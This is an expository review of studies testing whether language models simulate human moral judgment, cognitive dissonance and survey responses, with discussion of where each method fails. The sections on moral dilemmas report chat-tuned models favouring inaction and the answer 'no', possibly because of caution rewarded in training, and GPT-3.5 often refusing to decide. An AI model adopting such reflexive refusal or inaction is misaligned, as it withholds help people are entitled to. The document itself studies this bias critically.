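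GPT-3.5 certainly did more than separate good acts from bad ones, but a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings is not enough to show it, because human ratings can fall into two widely separated groups. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for 30 of Dillion's scenarios. People's average rating was at least 2.4 for every good act and −1.96 or lower for every bad one. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages across all 30 acts. The published averages give a correlation of about 0.56 within the 14 bad acts and −0.1 within the 16 good ones. These two figures are rough, because the groups are small and the model rated most acts close to the ends of the scale. Still, most of the 0.99 comes from the gap between good and bad acts.

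A model judging an act might weigh intention and harm as people do, or it might predict what people usually write about such acts. To find out which, researchers need scenarios where the two processes give different answers.

### Small edits that change the act

Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded the 30 original scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. In one original, a person works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. The reworded version changes "wrongfully" to "rightfully". People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed.

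| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Giving someone a coat when it was cold → warm | 3.09 → 1.41 | 3.04 → 3.50 |

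The researchers used ratings from 374 people in the United States, each of whom saw either the original or the reworded scenarios. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a fine-tuned version of that Llama model. They told both people and models that strange words in the scenarios were not mistakes. The models also received examples with ratings and answered each query ten times.

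People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign in none. This table shows how far the ratings moved on average, in either direction, and how well each model agreed with people before and after the rewording.

| | Average shift | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
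| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | about 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

The evidence that Llama and Centaur respond to rewording differently from people is weaker than the evidence for the two GPT models. The correlation between original and reworded ratings was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The Chow test checks whether separate lines for people and a model fit their ratings better than one shared line. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (p = 0.007) and Centaur (p = 0.003), so the rewording affected the models differently from people. Centaur's training on human choices made little difference here.

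Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize according to the similarity of the text rather than its meaning. They argue that we should expect this from training on text, which doesn't guarantee human-like answers to a sentence that looks familiar but describes something new. GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit this account well. It gave the old answer even though the question had changed, as it would if it were remembering or imitating verdicts. Llama and Centaur fit the account less well. Their ratings moved more than half as far as people's, so they were responding to at least some of the changes in meaning.

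The reworded scenarios are also harder to judge. In one, a person closes an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another, a morgue employee removes pepperoni pizza from a dead body. People disagreed more about most of the reworded acts than about the originals, so an average near zero may come from sharply divided opinions. They also gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection. Some of them probably overlooked the changed word or assumed a harmless meaning, much as readers miss the error when asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, and newer models might detect more of the edits.

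Models can also react to changes that should make no difference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments, because the results depended partly on how researchers had presented the options.

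### A preference for inaction and for the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used dilemmas instead of ratings of single acts. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the others, where breaking a moral rule would have better consequences overall, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias.

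In a second study with 474 people, the researchers varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. Suppose a model answers "no" 70% of the time to "Should I report my colleague?" and 60% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" It favours silence 70% of the time with the first wording and 40% with the second. The average is 55%, a slight omission bias. The available actions are the same in both wordings, so the 30-point gap is a separate bias towards the word "no".

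Most of the models had this second bias, and people did not. Cheung and colleagues reported GPT-4o as the exception in an earlier version of the paper. A third study with 491 people found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, so they are not limited to stories about life and death.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 with different training. The version fine-tuned for chat showed both biases, but the base model and Centaur did not. According to 404 Media, the researchers think the biases may come from companies' efforts to align the models with what the companies and their users consider good behaviour for a chatbot. Raters may prefer cautious advice, and a model rewarded for it may learn to answer "no" even when "no" is the drastic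 option.

Cheung and colleagues call this only some evidence that fine-tuning for chat caused the biases. The comparison covers one family of models and does not show which part of the training was responsible. A base model can also lack a bias because its answers are noisy.

The base model had learned from an enormous amount of human text without acquiring the omission bias, which appeared only in the version trained to be an assistant. If the explanation is right, the bias is unlikely to share a cause with the human one or to come from imitating human text. A study that recorded only the direction of the bias would still count it as a human-like result, because people and chat models are biased in the same direction.

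### Trolley problems

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Pulling the lever or pushing the man is the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives. Many people who would pull the lever refuse to push the man, which is consistent with the deontological view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

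In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas of this kind and collected 20,498 decisions. The models intervened 64% of the time, compared with an average of 52% for people. Cheung and colleagues found the opposite, with models favouring inaction more than people did. Engel and colleagues counted a refusal to decide as not intervening, which lowered the models' intervention rate, so their handling of refusals cannot explain the difference.

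The two studies used different models and material. Cheung and colleagues aimed for realistic dilemmas, while Engel and colleagues used famous philosophical puzzles, and the training text contains many utilitarian arguments about these. Part of Engel's human data also came from a website of absurd trolley problems, whose visitors may answer less seriously than paid participants or may not be typical of the public. It is therefore too early to say whether models are generally more or less willing to act than people.

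The models and people also disagreed about particular cases, which the average doesn't show. Engel and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the models' rate of intervention and the human rate across dilemmas. The two rates would have risen and fallen together if the models had responded to the differences between dilemmas as people do.

The models were also told which principle to follow. One instruction said that human dignity is absolute and rules out weighing lives against each other. It had almost no effect on GPT-4, whose answers stayed utilitarian. The newer o3-mini followed it closely, but did not balance dignity against the number of lives saved when a different instruction called for that. GPT-3.5's answers changed with the instructions, but it often refused to decide.

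Engel and colleagues later repeated the experiment with models from four other companies. According to the abstract of the new version, reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions about principles. The models therefore differ in how far their answers are from people's, but these results do not show them departing in opposite directions.

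Models from one company can differ just as much. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers of two OpenAI models, each asked for advice 1,000 times on each dilemma. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man off the footbridge, but o1-mini did 40.1% of the time. Both models endorsed pulling the lever more often than pushing the man, as people do, so an experimenter who checked only for that ordering would have judged both models human-like.

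### People respond to wording too

People's moral judgments can also be inconsistent, so inconsistency alone does not separate models from people. Engel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found pulling the lever less acceptable when the same lever case appeared alongside the footbridge case. *A moral Turing test* compared 30 people with two versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the models reproduced the usual difference between impersonal dilemmas, such as pulling the lever, and personal ones, such as pushing someone off the footbridge.

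However, a shared mechanism would lead people and models to respond to the same details, and on the evidence so far they often do not. In Cheung's study, swapping "yes" and "no" changed most models' decisions but not people's. In Schröder's study, people reacted strongly to the word "rightfully", but GPT-4o-mini did not.

In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested this more systematically with 22 models. They took moral dilemmas and added details about consequences, emotions or relationships that psychologists know affect human judgment. These details shifted nearly all the models' judgments towards breaking the rule. But the details that affected the models most were not the ones that affected people most, and models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the details as people did.

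Another reply is that average ratings are good enough for some purposes, whatever produced them. Dillion and colleagues suggest using models to try out early ideas, test draft questions before a study, or add a check after collecting human data. For example, a psychologist choosing 50 mildly bad acts from a list of 1,000 could ask a model to make a first selection and have people rate only those. Mistakes at that stage do little harm because people still do the final rating. Dillion and colleagues advise researchers to change their minds only slightly in response to a model's answers.

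They also point out that a model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce the variety of human opinion to its most common answer. In Schröder's ratings, for example, people gave the execution of surrendering enemy soldiers an average of −2.49, with a standard deviation of 2.37, so they disagreed widely. GPT-4o-mini answered −4 all ten times. The same problem arises when models simulate survey respondents.

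Other uses raise a practical difficulty. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), a reply to Dillion and colleagues, argues that human subjects are indispensable in several ways. According to Schröder and colleagues' summary of one of its arguments, even a model that nearly always matched people would leave some doubt about the next study. Removing that doubt would require human data, which would make the model's answers unnecessary. This applies less where a model has already passed many tests on closely similar material, as in the example of the 1,000 acts.

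### From agreement to conduct

Predicting what a model will do is a harder problem for developers than estimating average ratings is for psychologists, because developers care most about situations where the right course is unclear or the details are unusual, and models agree least with people there. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum with many people's judgments of each. The models matched the human judgments when people largely agreed, but the match worsened sharply as disagreement grew. A test made up mostly of rescues and thefts would not show this decline, because nearly everyone agrees about those.

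High agreement with human moral ratings shows that a model can tell rescue from murder, and a model that couldn't would be unsafe in almost any role. It is much weaker evidence that the model will notice the detail that makes an ordinary request wrong. Suppose an assistant managing a clinic's files has learned that deleting outdated records is acceptable. A request to delete current patients' records may differ by a single word, and an assistant that treats the two requests alike could do serious damage even if its moral ratings correlated at 0.99 with people's.

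Testing models on pairs of cases that differ in one morally relevant detail, and on pairs that differ only in wording, would give a better forecast. The model should change its answer when the moral detail changes but not when only the wording does. Even then, the test would measure only what the model says about an act. All the studies described here asked models for ratings, choices or advice, and none observed what a model did when it could carry out the act itself.

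## Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

People's actions can change their later opinions. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs on a board. They then offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who told this lie for $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who told it for $20.

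In later experiments, people wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed, and their views moved towards it. The shift was larger if they felt free to refuse to write the essay. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones found in 1967 that a small payment changed attitudes more than a large one only when people were free to refuse.

Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises the theory as saying that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, which motivates them to remove the conflict. The amount of dissonance depends on how many thoughts conflict and how many fit together, with important thoughts counting for more. Students who lied for $1 lacked the good reason to lie that $20 gave the others, and could most easily remove the conflict by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. An order to write an essay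 works like the $20, because it gives the writer a reason to write it.

### Two theories with the same prediction

Daniel Bem argued in 1967 that discomfort was not needed to explain the result. According to his self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they infer other people's. Someone who hears a student praise the tasks for $1 will probably think he means it, but will suspect that a student paid $20 did it for the money. Bem thought the students drew the same conclusions about themselves. He described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess a participant's rating. Their guesses showed the same pattern as the real ratings, although they had told no lie and had no conflict to resolve.

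In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's language model Gemma 2 to simulate participants based on these theories. Before acting, the Festinger version listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for contradictions and chose a way to resolve any serious one. The Bem version instead answered three questions about its own behaviour. A third version, based on Elliot Aronson's theory, counted only conflicts with a person's image of themselves as moral or competent. All three reproduced the human results in three classic experiments, including the one with the boring tasks. Matyas and colleagues had to adjust the scenarios by hand to get stable results, so the simulations are poor evidence for any of the theories. But they show that three different procedures can produce the same change of attitude.

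In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper devised an experiment to distinguish Festinger's theory from Bem's. If discomfort causes attitude change, people who blame their discomfort on something else should change their attitudes less. Zanna and Cooper gave participants a pill with no active ingredient and told some that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and others that it would have no side effects. The participants then wrote an essay against their own views, some with a free choice about whether to write it and others without.

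Among people who expected no side effects, free choice increased attitude change. Among those who expected to feel tense, it made almost no difference, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. Those who expected to feel relaxed changed their attitudes even more when they had a choice. Bem's theory does not predict that the pill would matter, since it involves no unease that people could blame on the pill. Zanna and Cooper could tell the theories apart because they manipulated a state that only one theory required.

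*A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* reports that psychologists came to accept both Bem's self-perception theory and dissonance theory, but for different situations. Self-perception theory fits when people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance theory fits when their behaviour clearly contradicts their beliefs.

### The Putin essays

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the essay experiment for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for an essay of about 600 words arguing either that Vladimir Putin was a good leader or that he was a bad one. They told it that it could "freely choose" which to write, but that they already had essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In a control condition, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

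The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to use its broad knowledge of Putin, not the essay. It rated his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7, answering each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another. In 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin higher after a favourable essay than after the control essay, and lower after an unfavourable one.

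A second study, of 900 conversations, added a condition that gave GPT-4o no choice. The prompt said that it "must" write a particular kind of essay and ended with "I insist". The table gives the average of the four ratings on a standardised scale, where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
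| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Apparent choice widened the gap by about a third. In the original units, the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher, and his impact on Russia two points higher, after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one. The article also says the researchers confirmed the result with essays about Chinese president Xi Jinping and Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

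Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as far larger than those in people. They use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. The d was 4.18 with a choice and 3.23 without one. But this comparison exaggerates the difference from people, because one model's answers to a repeated question vary much less than different people's answers. In one pilot study, a gap of about three points on the leadership question gave a d of 7.9 because the standard deviation was only about 0.4. Among people whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same gap would give a d of about 2. A shift of one or two points is still large for a short essay about a famous politician to produce.

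The effect of choice might also have arisen because GPT-4o wrote more convincing essays when it had a choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 Putin essays for clarity, positivity and similar qualities. Controlling for these ratings reduced the effect only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53 on the standardised scale. Essay quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a few ratings cannot capture every difference between the essays. Most of the team's twelve pilot studies also supported the main results, but a few showed a less clear effect of choice, particularly those with weaker manipulations.

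### What kind of self?

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They reason that the effect of choice implies an agent who chooses, at least as a point of reference. They do not claim that the model is conscious, has free will or feels dissonance as people do. They think the effects are most likely a kind of emergent mimicry, and say they cannot know how closely it reflects the human mechanism. But in the same discussion they also attribute to the model a human-like motivational drive towards consistency, a claim about mechanism that goes further than their data.

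Later work by Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji suggests that text in the prompt can supply this point of reference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes a word-association task in which GPT, Gemini and Claude paired positive words with their own names and negative words with competitors' names. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface, where the prompt did not tell the models who they were, and returned when they added that information. When they gave a model a false identity, the model favoured that identity.

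### Criticism and reply

A language model's context window is the text it can draw on when producing its next word. A favourable essay in that window could make favourable words more likely later, without anything resembling dissonance. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, especially since GPT-4o's ratings moved a great deal even when it was ordered to write the essay, a result that is unusual in people. But they argue that it cannot explain the effect of choice.

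Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. In each version, either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The ratings followed the essay's slant in both cases, which is strong evidence that the basic shift does not require the model to write the essay. The result is less informative about the effect of choice, because the replications did not vary choice. Finding an effect in both cases also does not show whether the model's own essays had a larger one.

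Cummins and colleagues also object that the context window is not a rival hypothesis, since all of a model's output depends on it. They note that arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the effect of choice is any different. This objection has some merit, because the two prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. One contained "must" and "I insist", while the other asked for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader".

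In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny that they treated the model as a person, pointing out that they described its behaviour as mimicry. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

### Why a text predictor might respond to choice

Bem's experiment gives a reason to doubt Lehr and colleagues' assumption that choice would not affect next-word prediction. His observers predicted a stranger's attitude from a description, and took into account whether the stranger had another reason for acting. A model that predicts text well should do the same. A writer who could have argued either side and chose to praise Putin is more likely to continue favourably than one who was ordered to praise him. GPT-4o could therefore respond to choice by continuing the conversation as such a writer would, without any conflict of its own.

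The result may also reflect contamination, because GPT-4o could have learned from textbooks that free choice increases attitude change. According to the Harvard Gazette article, demonstrations of dissonance are standard material in introductory psychology courses. Lehr and colleagues also based their choice prompt on typical instructions from human experiments. But the same textbooks would predict little change under orders, and GPT-4o's ratings moved a great deal in that condition, so remembered findings cannot explain the whole pattern.

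Dissonance also requires an existing attitude that the essay contradicts, and GPT-4o may have had no firm view of Putin's leadership. In the first pilot study, its average rating of him after the control essay was almost exactly 4, which meant "neither good nor bad". If a person with such a neutral attitude changed it after writing an essay, self-perception would be a likelier explanation than dissonance.

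There is little evidence from other models. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) report that several of the models they tested for cognitive dissonance contradicted themselves, but this is different from changing an attitude to remove a contradiction. In the simulations by Matyas and colleagues, Gemma 2 showed no attitude change when it played a participant without being given the steps of any theory. That result is evidence against a general tendency toward such attitude change in language models, although the set-up differed greatly from a direct conversation with GPT-4o.

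### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To remove the differences between the essays, researchers could start by inserting the same essay into every conversation as the model's own reply. The prompt before it would either offer a choice or give an order, with the two versions closely matched in tone and wording. If the ratings only follow the slant of nearby text, the choice should no longer affect them. If it still does, the model is responding to the circumstances in which the essay came about.

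The researchers could then present the same essay as the work of a stranger who either chose the topic or was told to write about it. They would ask GPT-4o to give its own view of Putin and to predict the stranger's. If GPT-4o relies on general knowledge of how people write, the stranger's choice should affect its prediction about as much as its own choice affects its ratings after it writes an essay. This result would favour imitation but would not rule out a dissonance-like process in the model's own case.

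Varying the essay topic would test whether the effect of choice depends on a conflict between the essay and the model's existing views. If GPT-4o has something like dissonance, choice should make the most difference when the essay contradicts a view the model otherwise states consistently. If it instead infers its view from what it has written, choice should make more difference on topics where it has no settled view. A model that only imitates people could still reproduce the human pattern on both kinds of topic, so a clear result would be stronger evidence that GPT-4o behaves like people than of why it does.

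Telling GPT-4o that something had made it tense would be a poor substitute for Zanna and Cooper's pill, because its training data may describe their experiment. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could run a closer equivalent by looking for a pattern that appears when an essay conflicts with the model's earlier answers, and then suppressing it. If the pattern is part of a dissonance-like process, the effect of choice should shrink while the model's knowledge of Putin and its general tendency to follow nearby text remain intact. If suppressing the pattern also made the model's predictions about the stranger less accurate, the model would probably be applying a general representation of conflicted people to itself, and it would be hard to tell imitation from a functional analogue of dissonance.

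Deleting the essay before asking for the ratings would be less informative than it seems. The shift would presumably disappear, because a model without a memory feature retains nothing from text it can no longer see. But human attitude change can depend on memory too. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people chose between items they had rated similarly. Afterwards they rated the chosen items higher and the rejected ones lower, but only if they correctly remembered which they had chosen. This held for both healthy participants and patients with amnesia.

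## Simulated survey respondents and simulated experiments

Lehr and colleagues ran their experiment on GPT-4o hundreds of times and treated the model as a single subject. Other researchers ask one model to play many different people, each with their own age, income and politics, and compare its answers with those from a real survey or experiment.

Low response rates give pollsters a commercial reason to be interested in simulated respondents. Only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and messages and complete an interview, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. Gallup and other polling companies have started to investigate whether simulated respondents could help. Verasight is a survey company, so it has a commercial interest in whether they can.

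### Persona prompting

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person with stated traits. Researchers usually take those traits from someone who took part in a real survey and insert them into a template. This example follows the template that Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*:

> The year is 2016. You are 52, married, white and female. You finished high school and earn $50,000 a year. You are a moderate, a registered Independent, and you sometimes follow politics. From 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), how do you feel about the Republican Party?

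The software draws one answer, such as 45, from the model's probabilities. The researcher records it as that participant's simulated answer, starts a new conversation, and fills in the template with the next participant's details. After a few thousand rounds, each participant has both a real and a simulated answer. If a question has only a few options, the researcher can record the probability of each option instead of drawing one answer.

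A base model has learned from text by many kinds of people, and a description of the writer changes which continuation is likely. For example, "Trump" is a much more likely continuation of "I am a strong Republican, and in 2016 I voted for" than of "In 2016 I voted for". So if persona prompting works, the simplest explanation is that the model is imitating human text.

### Likeness to human subgroups

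Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed a standard for simulated samples, which they call algorithmic fidelity. A model has it to the extent that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in its output mirror those in real groups of people. They set four minimum criteria:

- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona's background from the answers.
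- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data.

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, and wrote the personas in the first person. Internet users are not a representative sample of the population, so the researchers took the backgrounds from national surveys. If V is a vote and B a background, the share of people voting a certain way is

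P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Suppose a model gives young people a 30% chance of voting Republican and older people 60%. If 80% of the writers in its training text were young, it would by default predict a Republican share of 36%. If only 40% of voters are young, the correct weighting gives 48%. The method fixes the mix of backgrounds, but still relies on the model to predict correctly within each one.

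In the first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as people had done in an earlier survey. The researchers then asked 2,873 people to judge the lists. These judges thought that humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily produce. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

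The second study compared GPT-3's simulated votes with the votes people reported in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. This table shows how often the two agreed.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |
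| Black respondents | 97% | 96% | 94% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included how groups voted in 2020. But the personas stated each person's party and ideology. Predicting that everyone votes for their own party would also be right about nearly all strong partisans, and predicting that Black Americans vote Democratic would be very accurate too. GPT-3's accuracy was close to chance among independents, for whom no such rule is available. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters especially hard to predict. Bisbee and colleagues later found that most of the performance in their own study came from the political details in the personas.

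The results of a third study are harder to explain with a simple party rule. GPT-3 predicted a person's answer to each of twelve survey questions from their answers to the other eleven. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of questions was related using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The average difference between the human and simulated values was only −0.026, and relationships that were weak in the human data were usually weak in GPT-3's data too.

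Argyle and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's human-like output comes from "human-like underlying concept associations". Their data support this modest claim about mechanism if "associations" means statistical links between traits and opinions. The data do not show that GPT-3 arrives at a vote as a voter does, by weighing candidates or following family and friends. The researchers also say that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

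### Too few opinions

Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group changes its answers, but they may still be far from that group's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They used 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it.

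Their measure takes account of how far apart the answers are. With N options in order, the agreement on one question is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the smallest average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the public answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount", and the other two options are "not much" and "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" needs half its answers to move by one step, so W is 0.5 and the agreement is 0.83. A model that always answers "not at all" scores only 0.17. The first model gets a respectable score although it never varies its answer, so a score on this scale needs a comparison.

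Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' survey answers with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups within it. Every group's answers were closer to the whole public's than any model's were. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people.

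The post-trained model davinci-003, which Dillion and colleagues used for their moral ratings, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Most Democrats also approved of Biden, but many did not, and they were divided on many other questions. Davinci-003 reproduced the most common answer among liberals and moderates but not the disagreement within those groups.

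The researchers then used personas to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three kinds of prompt and kept the best result for each question. Most models came somewhat closer to the intended group, but usually by about the same amount for every group, and they still represented the same groups badly.

Bisbee and colleagues found the same loss of variation in a much larger simulation. They had ChatGPT answer as each of 7,530 people from the ANES, about 30 times per person. Each time, it scored 16 groups, such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, from 0 to 100, for a total of about 3.6 million answers. The average scores were close to the human ones, but the simulated scores varied less.

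Researchers use the variation in a sample to calculate how uncertain their estimate is. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If 1,000 people's scores have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 0.79 points. If 1,000 simulated scores have a standard deviation of 10, it is 0.32, and a researcher could keep reducing it by running more simulations. This would give a more precise estimate of ChatGPT's average answer, but if that average is five points from the public's, more simulations would not reduce the difference.

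Bisbee and colleagues also used regression, which estimates how much each trait matters when the others stay the same, such as how much warmer married people feel towards Christians than single people of the same age, income and party do. Of the coefficients estimated from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from those estimated from human answers, and 32% of these had the opposite sign. So for about 15% of all coefficients, a researcher using ChatGPT's answers would have concluded that a trait had the opposite effect. ChatGPT's answers directly fail Argyle's fourth criterion here, though the model, prompt and questions differed from Argyle's.

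Small changes to the prompt also changed the results, and the same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model. The old version was available only until September of that year, so nobody can now repeat the original study exactly.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond opinions and also affects newer models. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared 34 models, in 45 configurations, with people on a phonemic fluency test, which involves naming as many words as possible that begin with a certain letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none reproduced the full range of human performance, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest by a wide margin. Combining the answers of several models did not reproduce that range either.

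More detailed personas might restore some variety. In *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose guiding each simulated participant with a structured interview based on personality theory, instead of a short list of traits.

### The order and labels of the options

A model may also choose an answer because of its position in the list of options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The US Census Bureau's 2019 data from this annual survey cover about 3.2 million people. In their main tests, the researchers used no personas and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer labels "A", "B" and so on.

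One question asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80% whatever A stands for. If A is "yes", 80% of the simulated population has given birth in the past 12 months. If the researcher swaps the options, the figure falls to 20%. Averaging over both orders gives an adjusted answer of 50%.

A second model's answers might depend partly on the question. In this invented comparison, both models favour the label "A", but only the second also favours the answer "no".

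| | "Yes" is option A | "Yes" is option B | Average for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Averaging the same numbers across the two orders shows how strongly each model prefers a label. Model 2 chooses A 50% of the time in the first order and 90% in the second, an average of 70%. A model with no label preference would average 50%, so Model 2's "A-bias" is 20 percentage points. Model 1's is 30 points.

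With more options, the researcher averages over every possible order, or over a large sample of orders if there are too many.

All 43 models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled "A", and the bias was strongest in the small models. People also tend to choose options that come first in a list, but the models still favoured "A" when the researchers moved that label to another position. A human respondent has no obvious reason to favour an option because of its label.

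After adjustment, the base models behaved almost exactly like Model 1. The measure was normalised entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when every answer is the same. A 90–10 split between two options has an entropy of about 0.47. In the census, entropy varies greatly between questions, because people are split almost evenly by sex but very few have just given birth. The base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of their size.

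Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This suggests another reading of Santurkar's results. If one group splits 55–45 on most questions and another splits 90–10, a model that answers at random will always seem to represent the first group better, even if its training text came entirely from the second. In the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, people with low incomes gave the most evenly spread answers among income groups, as did moderates among political groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Base models seemed to represent these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, gave the least even answers among age and marital-status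 groups.

Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options. That check rules out a preference for one position, but it cannot rule out this explanation, because averaging over orders reveals the even split. Davinci-003's near-certain answers are a separate problem, because a model that always chooses one option is not answering at random.

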